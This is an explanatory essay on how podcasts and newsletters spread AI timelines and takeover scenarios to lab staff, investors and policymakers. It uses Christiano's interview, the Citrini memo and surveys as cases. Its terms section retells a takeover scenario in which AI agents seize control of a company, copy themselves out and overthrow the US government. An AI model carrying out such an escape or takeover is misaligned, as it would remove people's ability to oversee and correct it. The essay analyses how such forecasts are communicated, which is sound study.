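# Long-form podcasts and newsletters as distribution channels for AI futures

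## What long-form podcasts and newsletters are, and how a forecast passes through them

A long-form podcast is an interview show whose episodes usually run from one to four hours, published as audio, video and often a written transcript. A newsletter is a publication that one author or a small team sends by email and posts online, often on Substack, with some of the content reserved for paying subscribers. The two overlap. Dwarkesh Patel distributes the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show with a following among AI researchers, through Substack. The business newsletter Stratechery offers interviews as text and audio, such as *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Both carry forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and descriptions of how it might escape human control, to an audience that includes people who build AI systems and, by some accounts,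 people who fund and regulate them.

### Terms

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. It is best given as probabilities over dates, because "20% by 2029 and 50% by 2040" contains more information than "2040" alone. Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.

A takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how AI systems could gain control that people cannot take back. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave one on Patel's show in November 2026. As Häggström (2026) retells it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government. The account is vivid, with a lot of concrete detail, sequence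 and imagery. Its vividness doesn't show how probable it is, because a forecaster can describe an unlikely event in great detail.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because an event given a 10% chance will usually not happen whether the forecaster is good or bad. Expressed confidence is how certain a speaker sounds, which can differ from the probability they give, as when someone sounds entirely sure that a risk is 10%.

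A message's reach is how many people, and which ones, receive it, and its influence is how far it changes what they believe or do. In April 2026 Patel interviewed Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and pressed him on competition and on sales to China. Within days, Kantrowitz (2026) told newsletter subscribers in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic* that Huang had stumbled, but that Nvidia's stock "didn't flinch". The interview clearly had reach, but any influence it had on investors did not show in the share price.

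A cautious forecaster gives wide ranges and states doubts. People often confuse this with expecting slow progress, but a host could invite plenty of guests who expect slow progress and still never invite a cautious one. Christiano is cautious and thinks progress may be fast. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he called his forecast for the full automation of AI research extremely uncertain and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Someone who flatly ruled out superintelligence before 2040 would expect slower progress than Christiano but be less cautious.

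A headline date conveys only a small part of a forecast, as a conversation that Patel set up as a debate shows. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) featured Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. They were asked how likely an intelligence explosion was before 2029, meaning that AI speeds up its own improvement until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought the gap was not very large, and Patel wrote that they agreed on much more than expected. Patel's summary also gives Kokotajlo's forecast simply as superintelligence "next year", so a reader can't tell how wide Kokotajlo's range is.

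### From private estimate to audience

Christiano's interview with Patel makes a good worked example, because much of what happened to the forecast is on public record.

A forecast starts as a private estimate, which its owner may never have written down. Christiano wrote one down on 9 September 2026, putting the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The figures were in a footnote, with a warning that they expressed subjective beliefs and did not come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates. Stating a belief as a number may already make it look more precise than it is.

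The next step is the invitation, where a forecast can be lost entirely because listeners never hear people whom no host invites. In a mid-2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described usually turning down people who ask to come on. When a host's choices make the people heard differ from those who could have been heard, the difference is called a selection effect. Christiano had already appeared on the podcast in October 2023, and the seat on OpenAI's board now gave any number Christiano named some news value, whatever its merits.

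Patel says in his update that he spends about two weeks preparing for each guest. He also says that writing an essay on scaling, the practice of improving AI models by making them larger and training them on more data, made his later AI interviews far better. This preparation can help a host raise objections that the guest would not have raised alone. But the host's own understanding of the subject also shapes the questions, so considerations outside it may never come up.

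During recording, a host's questions can turn a general worry into a number. In the transcript of Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano first described "a pretty severe risk" over the next 6 to 12 months. Patel asked whether this meant a risk of takeover, and then how large the risk was. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

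Christiano's spoken answer only picked the nearer of two round numbers, 1% and 10%, so it doesn't show that his estimate jumped from 4% to 10% in two months. By ratio, 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1% (10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1). His estimate probably did rise, though. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), a news story for The Next Web, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He had also spoken of a high risk within three years at a public lecture in Toronto a week before the episode came out, so the interview was not the source of the alarm, although the number may have been rounded there.

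The edit comes next, and it is the hardest stage to check from outside. If a host cuts a qualification and the transcript follows the finished cut, the published version won't show that anything is missing. A sponsor's message on the page for Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes an editor posting a rough cut and an AI agent matching Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. Patel also wrote in 2024 of occasional "duds" that never air.

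Patel titled the episode "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government", which keeps the word "could" but drops the probability and the condition. Patel restored both in the show notes, which give a 1 in 3 chance "absent any slowing down", but left out Christiano's "maybe" and applied the figure to the power to overthrow a government rather than to superintelligence. According to the title of an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel three months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI "will have" most of the world's computing power by 2028. In the notes to Patel's *Dylan Patel* (2026), the two companies are only "on track" for this within the next few years.

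Short clips can leave out even more, including the conditions on a forecast. In the Christiano interview, the warning about moving at full speed comes one sentence after the 10% figure, and the words "if we do not slow" come at the very end of the sentence about superintelligence. A clip that stopped a few seconds early would make a conditional forecast sound unconditional. The full transcript lets anyone look up the exact words, including the hedges. Patel's transcripts also add material that listeners would not have heard. The one for Christiano links to supporting documents, such as a research brief on the security of AI labs from the think tank RAND.

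Commentary followed within days. Constantin's story appeared on 17 November, the day after the episode, with "about 10%" in the headline and the conditions in the body. On 20 November, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the conversation in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published in the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz mostly paraphrases, warns that "some points are dropped", and puts the starkest claims first, including a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. In paraphrasing the 10% answer, Mowshowitz adds a personal judgment that a significant slowdown seems unlikely, but readers can check the paraphrase against the long quotation directly below it. Mowshowitz also recommends the whole episode over the summary.

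The press reported the Toronto lecture less accurately than the newsletters reported the podcast. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, omits the probability. In the body, Wilkins quotes it as "maybe 20 percent" and notes that the event also includes "collateral damage". Wilkins also reports a warning that AI accidents will become the likeliest cause of death within months, although the supporting quotation gives no date. This kind of compression therefore also happens outside podcasts. A listener with the full interview could recover the forecast more easily than a reader of that story.

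In the last stage, somebody in a lab, a fund or a government office uses the forecast. The clearest reaction to this episode comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician outside all three who writes a newsletter on AI risk. He had begun shortening his timelines the week before, and wrote that the episode "adds further fuel". He also passed on Christiano's caveat that timelines are highly uncertain. His reaction is weak evidence about the episode's influence, because he is one well-informed reader who was already moving in the same direction.

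The podcast's influence is also hard to separate from that of other routes. The trading firm Jane Street sponsors Patel's show, and in a message on the page for Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) it advertised its own panel in San Francisco that October, with Kokotajlo and Erdil among the speakers. Jane Street also said in the message that it had hosted a debate on the intelligence explosion in 2011, nine years before Patel's podcast existed. A Jane Street employee who now expects superintelligence soon might have got the idea from the show, the panel or a colleague.

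### The Dwarkesh Podcast, 2020 to 2026

Patel recorded the first episode in 2020, at 19, in a dorm room at the University of Texas at Austin. The show was then called The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century dinner club in Birmingham. According to an April 2026 New York Times profile, quoted at length in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!*, Patel was bored by online classes and sent a cold email to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, who became the first guest. Caplan helped him reach colleagues, including the economist Tyler Cowen, who later gave Patel a grant. Anil Varanasi, co-founder of a network-infrastructure company, sent him $10,000 to cover six months of work.

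Patel says the show had a few hundred listeners at that point and nearly ended several times: "I was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years." Patel moved to San Francisco and began building software demos on top of GPT models, intending to found a startup.

The turn towards AI was under way by 2023. That June, Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, a researcher who kept such a low profile that this was only Shulman's second podcast, as Patel said when introducing the guest (*Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, 2023). Christiano's first appearance followed in October. In 2024, a technical conversation with the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken went viral, which surprised Patel. By the middle of that year, Patel was describing an audience of hundreds of thousands.

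Journalists began to describe the show as one that insiders follow. TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) called it "vital listening for those working on the technology", while noting a criticism that such podcasts are too friendly to technology leaders. In April 2025 The Economist's *Dwarkesh Patel* called the host "Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster". Neither description is based on a published count of who listens. Even the total audience is known mainly from people close to the show, such as Caplan, whose *My Dwarkesh Story* puts it at "millions of subscribers". Patel's book of interview excerpts, *The Scaling Era*, came out in 2025. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History* compared it with an older tradition of oral history, which recorded steelworkers and coalminers because official archives had left them out.

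The show's forecasts have not moved steadily towards shorter timelines. In March 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast home page listed as its most popular posts Patel's essay "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" and an interview with the researcher Andrej Karpathy titled "AGI is still a decade away". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) Forecasts of slower progress can evidently find an audience there, although neither title sounds cautious. By November 2026 the host, Patel, had changed his view. After a year and a half of arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities, he defended an expectation of superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

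Other shows work differently:

- AXRP (2021) is a technical programme on which Daniel Filan interviews alignment researchers, Christiano among them, about their work.
- Lex Fridman's general-interest podcast covers AI among many other subjects, with long conversations and full transcripts such as *Transcript for Jensen Huang*.
- Newspapers have opinion podcasts, and Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned Kokotajlo for a New York Times audience that need not follow AI at all.
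- Lawfare Daily comes from a law and security publication, and in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026) its guests were two reporters who had investigated the head of OpenAI.

### The claim to be tested

The claim is that people with power over AI get their views about its future from forecasters who are more confident, more vivid and less accurate than others they could have heard. This claim depends on five premises.

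1. Long-form podcasts and newsletters are the main route by which AI timelines and takeover scenarios reach lab staff, investors and policymakers. Showing that these people listen is not enough, since they also have colleagues, reports, briefings and their own use of AI.
2. Hosts select guests for confidence and vividness. They may do so without meaning to, if they look for something else that tends to go with those traits.
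3. Guest circuits, the sets of shows among which the same guests move, multiply the selected voices, so that one forecast heard five times can pass for five forecasts.
4. Conversation and newsletter economics reward the same traits, whoever the guest or author is.
5. Confident and vivid forecasters are less accurate than cautious ones. If this is false, the other four premises describe a bias in style, and the audiences may be no worse informed for it.

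## Lab staff and investors as an audience

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks lab staff where their AI timelines came from and counts podcasts, newsletters, papers and colleagues separately. Investors have answered surveys about their research habits, but not about AI timelines. A survey of this kind would be the best evidence that podcasts and newsletters are the main route to both groups. Audience figures by employer would also help, but the public figures are totals. People in both groups have described what they read and why they acted, mostly to journalists or friends. Share prices provide further evidence about investors, and are exact but hard to interpret.

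### What lab researchers say they read

The most direct testimony comes from Patel's *AMA*, a March 2025 question-and-answer episode with Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Douglas said "we have all read almost all the blogs" that cover AI in depth, and that when a piece is high quality, people almost always share it on Twitter (now X) and read it. Patel added that if a piece is good enough, "literally everybody who matters" will read it.

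Their main example was *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. It argued that AGI was coming soon and that governments and investors had not realized how soon. Douglas recalled that at any event the following week, "every single person in the entire city" was talking about it.

Patel also argued more generally that good writing gets found very efficiently. A famous blogger had told him that he discovers an unknown writer about once a year, and that everyone else discovers the same writer about a week later. But the blogger can only count the writers who were found, so the anecdote can't show how many good writers go unnoticed.

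All three speakers were close to the people they were describing. Patel introduced Douglas and Bricken as friends. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Douglas is a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner and that the two discussed the essay. Patel thanked a foundation that Aschenbrenner used to run for supporting the podcast in its early days. People in this position would naturally hear about the essay wherever they went, so "the entire city" probably means the people in San Francisco who work on AI and go to the same events.

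The testimony is still useful evidence because neither researcher had an obvious reason to exaggerate how many blogs he reads. Bricken also mentioned in passing that the pseudonymous blogger Gwern had been a big influence on his thinking about how models learn. The testimony suggests that long, self-published writing can spread quickly through at least one leading lab. It is weaker evidence about podcasts, since the example was an essay that spread through X and conversation.

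The same episode shows that ideas also move from lab staff to the podcast. Patel said the show's output comes from a group chat, and from meeting Douglas, Bricken and a few others who feed him "ideas and nudges". A researcher at Anthropic who hears a familiar argument on the show may be hearing one that came from a colleague.

Something similar seems to have happened with *Situational Awareness*. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. A former OpenAI employee remembered Aschenbrenner previewing themes from the essay at an all-hands meeting. Douglas said the essay crystallized what many AI researchers had already felt, which fits his remark on Patel's show that a piece can be valuable for cleanly expressing what its readers already half know. Lab staff would not have got their timelines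 from an essay like this, but it could still influence them by giving them a shared vocabulary and letting each of them know that the others have read it.

Unlike outsiders, lab staff can also see results from models before release and talk to the people who trained those models. Douglas advised young people to get close to the frontier of research because the problems are "remarkably obvious" from there. Bricken described how one Anthropic employee built a memory system for a model playing Pokémon, and how another quickly improved on it. Someone who watches this happen doesn't need a podcast to learn how fast a weakness can disappear. The mathematical results that Christiano gave as a reason for alarm in November 2026 came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, so some staff there must have known about them before any listener did.

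When the three talked about changing their minds or plans, none of them credited a podcast or newsletter. Bricken had stopped paying into a retirement account because he found it hard to imagine the money sitting there until he was 60, but he did not say where his timeline came from. Patel had changed his mind about the possibility of an intelligence explosion within the previous week, after talking to people from the research group Epoch. He presumably passed on what he learned to his listeners.

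### Surveys of how researchers entered the field

It is easier to ask people what first drew them into AI safety, as surveys of entry routes do, but the evidence is thin. *How to become an AI safety researcher* is based on interviews with eleven researchers in various organizations and subfields about their careers. The idea came from an episode of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in which the researchers Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler told their own stories. Eleven interviews can illustrate different paths into the field, but they can't show what share of researchers came in through a podcast.

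A larger sample does not help if the questions lump the channels together. The survey discussed in *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* asked how many "books / articles / blogs / forum posts / documentaries / movies / podcasts" people had consumed, so even a perfect answer would not separate podcasts from forum posts. One respondent complained that the question measured whether someone reads two particular forums a lot, since nobody has read 200 books on the subject. The same respondent had no idea when their own total had passed 100, and suggested asking about hours instead.

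Even a better survey of this kind would leave a gap, because safety researchers are only some of the people who work at AI labs, and the engineers who train models may have come by quite different routes. What first interested someone in AI risk may also have little to do with the timeline they expect five years later, after working on several generations of models.

### What investors say they use

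The evidence on investors is better. For its *2026 Investor Survey* (2026), the communications firm Brunswick Group questioned 100 US fund managers and analysts in late 2025, half of them at hedge funds. It asked how important various sources were when they researched companies. These are the shares who answered "extremely" or "very" important:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Meetings with top executives | 77% |
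| Investor conference presentations | 65% |
| Interviews with former employees and other experts | 52% |
| Research from banks and brokers | 47% |
| Podcasts or in-depth interviews with management or competitors | 39% |
| Mainstream financial media | 29% |
| Newsletters from influential people in the industry | 28% |
| Newsletters from media companies | 20% |

Podcasts rank ahead of The Wall Street Journal and CNBC in this survey, but far behind meetings with executives. With only 100 respondents, each figure could easily be off by nearly ten points. The question was also about a particular kind of interview. Patel's conversation with Jensen Huang would count, because Huang ran a company that these investors might own, but a conversation with an independent forecaster about AI takeover probably would not.

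Financial advisers, who guide private clients, have similar habits. Bloomberg Media's *New Study Reveals How Financial Advisors Navigate News, AI and Emerging Investments* found that 43% of millennial advisers used podcasts and 40% used newsletters, more than their older colleagues. Neither survey covered the sources of respondents' expectations about AI. The results make it plausible that AI forecasts in podcasts and newsletters reach investors, but they don't show that investors first encounter the forecasts there or change what they do because of them.

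### The Citrini scenario

The best-known case of a newsletter apparently moving markets began on Sunday, 22 February 2026, when Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo to clients dated June 2028, by which time US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction".

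In the story, AI causes the crisis by working too well. With coding agents, companies can build their own software or threaten to, so software vendors lose their power to set prices. Companies across the economy then replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces other companies' profits and leads them to cut staff too. A normal recession eventually corrects itself, but this loop has "no natural brake" because AI keeps getting better and cheaper.

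Much of the memo follows the damage from one industry to the next. DoorDash, the food delivery company, is the "poster child" for businesses that depend on habit. People open its app because it is on their phone, while an AI agent checks twenty rivals for the lowest fee. Agents also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in digital currency. American Express loses these fees, and many of its well-paid customers also lose their jobs. The memo gives no probabilities for these events, but it describes them vividly, with invented Bloomberg headlines and a product manager who goes from earning $180,000 at Salesforce to $45,000 driving for Uber.

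On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1%. Several of the companies in the story fell much further, as did others, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, The Edge Singapore and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026):

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Explanation in market reports |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic said Claude could modernize COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers |
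| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | 9.9% | Fear of AI competition |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Its stakes in software companies, and limits that another firm, Blue Owl, had put on withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| American Express | 7.2% | The same fear, following research that warned of job losses |
| DoorDash | More than 6.5% | The Citrini scenario |
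| Mastercard | 5.8% | Fear of AI displacement |
| Visa | 4.5% | Fear of AI displacement |

The falls in American Express and DoorDash shares fit the memo closely, but IBM, which fell the most, had a separate explanation. There was also bad news unrelated to AI, as President Trump had threatened to raise global tariffs to 15% and tension between the US and Iran was growing. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) listed the tariffs first among the causes of the day's slump.

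Investors had also been selling shares of this kind before Citrini published its memo. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the memo appeared, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm. The index fell less on 23 February. In late 2025, investors surveyed by Brunswick Group had already ranked disruption from AI second among the risks that company bosses were underestimating.

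The timing on the day doesn't settle the matter, because markets can react late. The memo had been public since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened almost flat on Monday and briefly rose, as Sosnick (2026) noted with some surprise in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. This might suggest that investors had read the memo and dismissed it. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

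Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The memo probably contributed to the falls in payment and delivery shares, but nobody can say by how much. It also spread outside email, with ForkLog reporting 24.4 million views on X.

### Why a fall in price doesn't show belief

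Economists usually try to isolate the effect of news with an event study, which estimates how far a share price moved beyond what its normal relationship with the market would predict. If American Express normally moved in line with the S&P 500, the index's fall would account for about 1 point of its 7.2% drop, leaving about 6 unexplained. Those 6 points would still include the effects of everything else that affected payment companies that day. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that such estimates are especially unreliable in volatile periods and when the timing of an event is related to market conditions. Both problems probably apply to a memo about AI disruption that appeared during a selloff over AI disruption.

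Even a perfect estimate of the memo's effect would not show that investors believed it. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the crisis never happens and $40 if it does. Investors who think the crisis has a 2% chance should pay $98.80. If they read the memo and raise that to 10%, they should pay $94, almost 5% less, even though they still think the crisis is very unlikely. Some traders may sell only because they expect others to sell.

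Trading volume is a more direct sign of attention than price. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study centred on 24 February, with a price window that also covers the 23rd. Volume was far above normal for companies that provide services exposed to AI, but it was almost as high for the comparison companies. Only part of this attention turned into sharp price falls, which shows that attention can spread more widely than selling. The study was not about Citrini, so it can't show what people were reading.

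Some of the memo's most attentive readers disagreed with it. Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that Fortune (2026) described as dismantling the "viral narrative". Citadel argued, among other things, that replacing office workers as quickly as the memo described would take enormous computing power. The CHRO Association's *The blog post that rattled Wall Street* collected other criticism, including from the economist Marco Annunziata, who compared the memo to *War of the Worlds*.

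Vivid stories can change professional investors' decisions for the worse. *Mispricing Narratives after Social Unrest* (Ba, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2024) studied financial predictions about police suppliers after protests over policing. Telling people about the context of the protests made their predictions less accurate, while information about the companies' products made them more accurate. Mutual funds in areas with protests were also 20% less likely to hold the shares afterwards. Whether Citrini's story had such an effect depends on what its readers expected before and after reading it, which nobody seems to have measured.

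### Aschenbrenner's fund

Investors who put money in Aschenbrenner's hedge fund made a more deliberate choice than traders who sold shares on a Monday when the market fell. He launched the fund at about the time he published his essay Situational Awareness, and gave it the same name. It buys shares in companies that should benefit if AI advances quickly, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, and bets against industries that could lag.

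By October 2025, the fund Situational Awareness managed more than $1.5 billion. According to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, its assets reached $45 billion at the start of July 2026, then fell to about $10 billion within the month as AI shares dropped and its lenders demanded more collateral. It sold most of its public investments to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. The latest figure, from Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* on 19 November 2026, is more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

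Reports disagree about how large the fund was before the crisis. Hedgeweek says more than $20 billion, while Calcalist, citing Reuters, says the fund's public portfolio was worth about $16 billion and lost 67% in July. The $45 billion figure may include borrowed money, since some banks had offered to lend the fund four or five times its capital. None of these figures measures how much money the essay attracted, because they also reflect investment gains and losses.

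Aschenbrenner attracted his early backers in several ways. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, three years before the essay. The investor Nat Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, told Goldman that he had found the essay "provocative" and that he also valued the team's inside knowledge of AI. Another hedge fund manager was impressed by Aschenbrenner's explanation of why he had not started a venture capital fund.

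Writing helped attract at least Friedman, and perhaps Duncan, as backers. None of the backers credited a podcast, although Aschenbrenner had discussed the potential profits from AGI in a four-hour interview with Patel tied to the launch. They also gave their reasons after the fund had done well, and Duncan advises it.

Duncan's account also includes the clearest report of Aschenbrenner influencing someone else's trade. During the panic over DeepSeek in January 2025, Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares while others were selling. A large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." If the story is accurate, his opinion changed what that fund did, but the analyst could have learned it from a phone call as easily as from anything Aschenbrenner had published.

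Fortune (2025), in a reporter's reflection on the same story, described the fund's backers as "literally investing in a worldview". That may be true of some of them, but Duncan, who invested his own money, also said that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong". An investor can back a forecast that will probably fail if the payoff is large enough.

The investors also overlap with the guests and sponsors of Patel's show. Jane Street, which sponsors the show, has money in Aschenbrenner's fund. Carl Shulman, whom Patel interviewed in 2023, became the fund's director of research. People in this circle can hear forecasts directly from the forecasters, and some help pay for the podcast that brings those forecasts to everyone else.

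## Policymakers as an audience

The media habits of Washington's policymakers are better documented than those of AI researchers because lobbying and public relations firms want to know how to reach policymakers. Several of these firms published surveys in 2026 showing that podcasts and newsletters reach many people in government. The surveys do not show what those people learn about AI from these sources.

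### Surveys of Washington insiders

The most direct figures on podcasts come from We Ask DC, a joint project of the public affairs firm DCI and the polling company Victory Phones. It surveyed 400 people from a list of more than 20,000 it considers influential in Washington, including policymakers, political professionals, advocates and issue experts. The news service The Center Square reported that half said podcasts rival or exceed traditional media in influence, and 36% said podcasts were their main source of information while commuting (Beecher Local, *Washington insiders*, 1 June 2026).

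These figures are easy to overinterpret. "Rival or exceed" combines two answers, so the half who chose it may include many people who think podcasts only match newspapers and television. The Center Square does not quote the question, so it is unclear whether respondents meant influence on themselves or on Washington in general. The two can be very different. In the same survey, 53% said social media had overtaken traditional media in shaping politics and policy, yet only 9% trusted social media most. The commuting figure may partly reflect the fact that people can't read briefings while driving.

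DCI and Victory Phones give a margin of error of 4.85%, which is what a random sample of 400 from a list of 20,000 would produce. This accounts only for random sampling error, not for how the firms chose the 20,000 names or whether people who listen to a lot of podcasts were more willing to answer.

For newsletters, the main source is the 2026 Policy Insiders' Media Habits report from Avoq (2026), another public affairs firm. Avoq found that Republican insiders read newsletters significantly more than other news sources. Democrats mostly read news sites, while "MAGA insiders", whom Avoq counts separately, favour X and search engines. The respondents belong to a panel run by the research firm Quadrant Strategies. Avoq's announcement does not include the number of respondents or the wording of the questions.

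Most of the newsletters that policymakers read are probably not written by AI forecasters. In Avoq's 2024 survey of 200 insiders, half from each party, the most popular newsletter was Politico Playbook, a daily briefing on political news, according to PR Daily's *By the Numbers*. Politico Influence and Punchbowl News AM were also popular. An aide who reads all three every day may never have opened the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. Just over half of the respondents listened to podcasts regularly (58% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans), and many of their favourites came from NPR and The New York Times.

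Avoq also asked in 2024 what influences policy decisions. Other people who influence policy came first, with 62% calling them a very big or somewhat big influence, followed by national journalists at 59% and Google searches at 58%. This reliance on other people makes the role of podcasts harder to measure, because if a staff member hears a forecast on a podcast and repeats it at a meeting, everyone else there will remember hearing it from a colleague.

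The largest of the 2026 surveys had a similar problem, as Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* gives no figin its coverage for podcasts or newsletters. The consultancy Penta Group questioned 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. A chatbot can pass on a forecast from a podcast transcript without the user knowing where it came from. But six in ten of these policymakers use AI every day, so they can judge for themselves what it can do.

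### How the public compares

The general public relies much less on podcasts and newsletters for news. For Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), the polling firm asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June about the news they get "on a smartphone, computer, or tablet". The question was how often they got it from each of these channels:

| Channel | Often | At least sometimes |
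|---|---|---|
| Social media | 41% | 75% |
| News websites or apps | 37% | 76% |
| Search engines | 29% | 75% |
| Email newsletters | 11% | 37% |
| Podcasts | 11% | 34% |
| AI chatbots | 4% | 19% |

The podcast figure is close to the 32% in Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*, up 10 points from 2020.

Washington insiders almost certainly use newsletters more than the public does. About 65% of the insiders in Avoq's 2024 survey read one every day, while only 11% of the public often get news from them. The gap for podcasts is harder to measure because surveys variously ask whether people listen "regularly", "often" or "while commuting". Still, a forecast in a newsletter is more likely to reach a congressional aide than an average voter.

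### What officials believe about AI timelines

None of these surveys covers where people learned about AI timelines. However, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed people in national security about what timelines they expect. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The 111 respondents included retired generals, former senior officials and people still serving in government.

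Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. More than half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they would accept. In their foreword to the full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner described a national conversation about AI that was "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". At least among these respondents, expectations were not far behind the industry's.

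They could have got these expectations from podcasts, but the news about Claude Mythos is an obvious alternative. Anthropic announced the model, whose hacking abilities alarmed the US government, just before the survey opened. Many respondents had probably heard about it through their jobs, since 93% had worked on AI policy in some way. People willing to answer seventy questions about AI also probably think about it more than most officials do.

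### The All-In network and the White House

Technology investors David Sacks, David Friedberg, Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis host the podcast All-In. It appears to have closer ties to the Trump administration than any other technology podcast. Basu (2026) describes these ties in the Axios article *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*.

Sacks spent the first year of Trump's second term as the president's "AI czar", or chief adviser on AI. He based the administration's policy on moving fast, removing regulation and treating China, rather than a catastrophe caused by AI, as the main threat. After leaving the White House, he became co-chair of the president's science council, of which Friedberg is also a member. In September 2026, Palihapitiya was among the people suggested for a new AI czar job. Brad Gerstner, who often fills in on the show, helped devise Trump Accounts, a programme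 of investment accounts for children. Calacanis is the exception, and often criticizes Trump on Iran and inflation.

The clearest example of Sacks affecting a decision concerns a plan for the government to review powerful AI models before release. Trump had revoked President Biden's safety-testing order on the first day of his second term, but in May 2026 his administration began to consider something similar. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, a model made by Anthropic. The newsletter's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but Basu gives the same explanation.

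The plan called for a 90-day review. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI development and that the review could slow American labs while China moved ahead. The White House postponed the executive order and cancelled the signing ceremony. The think tank CSIS discussed this on its podcast, in *Pope Leo Weighs in on AI and Trump Postpones Mythos-Inspired Executive Order*. In June, Trump signed a weaker version.

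Sacks, a host of All-In, helped to weaken the plan, but the podcast itself may have played no part. He could speak to the president directly, and other people in the industry were making the same argument. Officials had first considered the review because of what a model could do, which didn't depend on anyone in the White House hearing the podcast either.

In September, safety warnings from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, attracted a lot of attention in Washington. The All-In hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the backlash as an orchestrated campaign by "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang paused a live interview at the All-In Summit to take a call from Trump, who described fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". The audience responded raucously.

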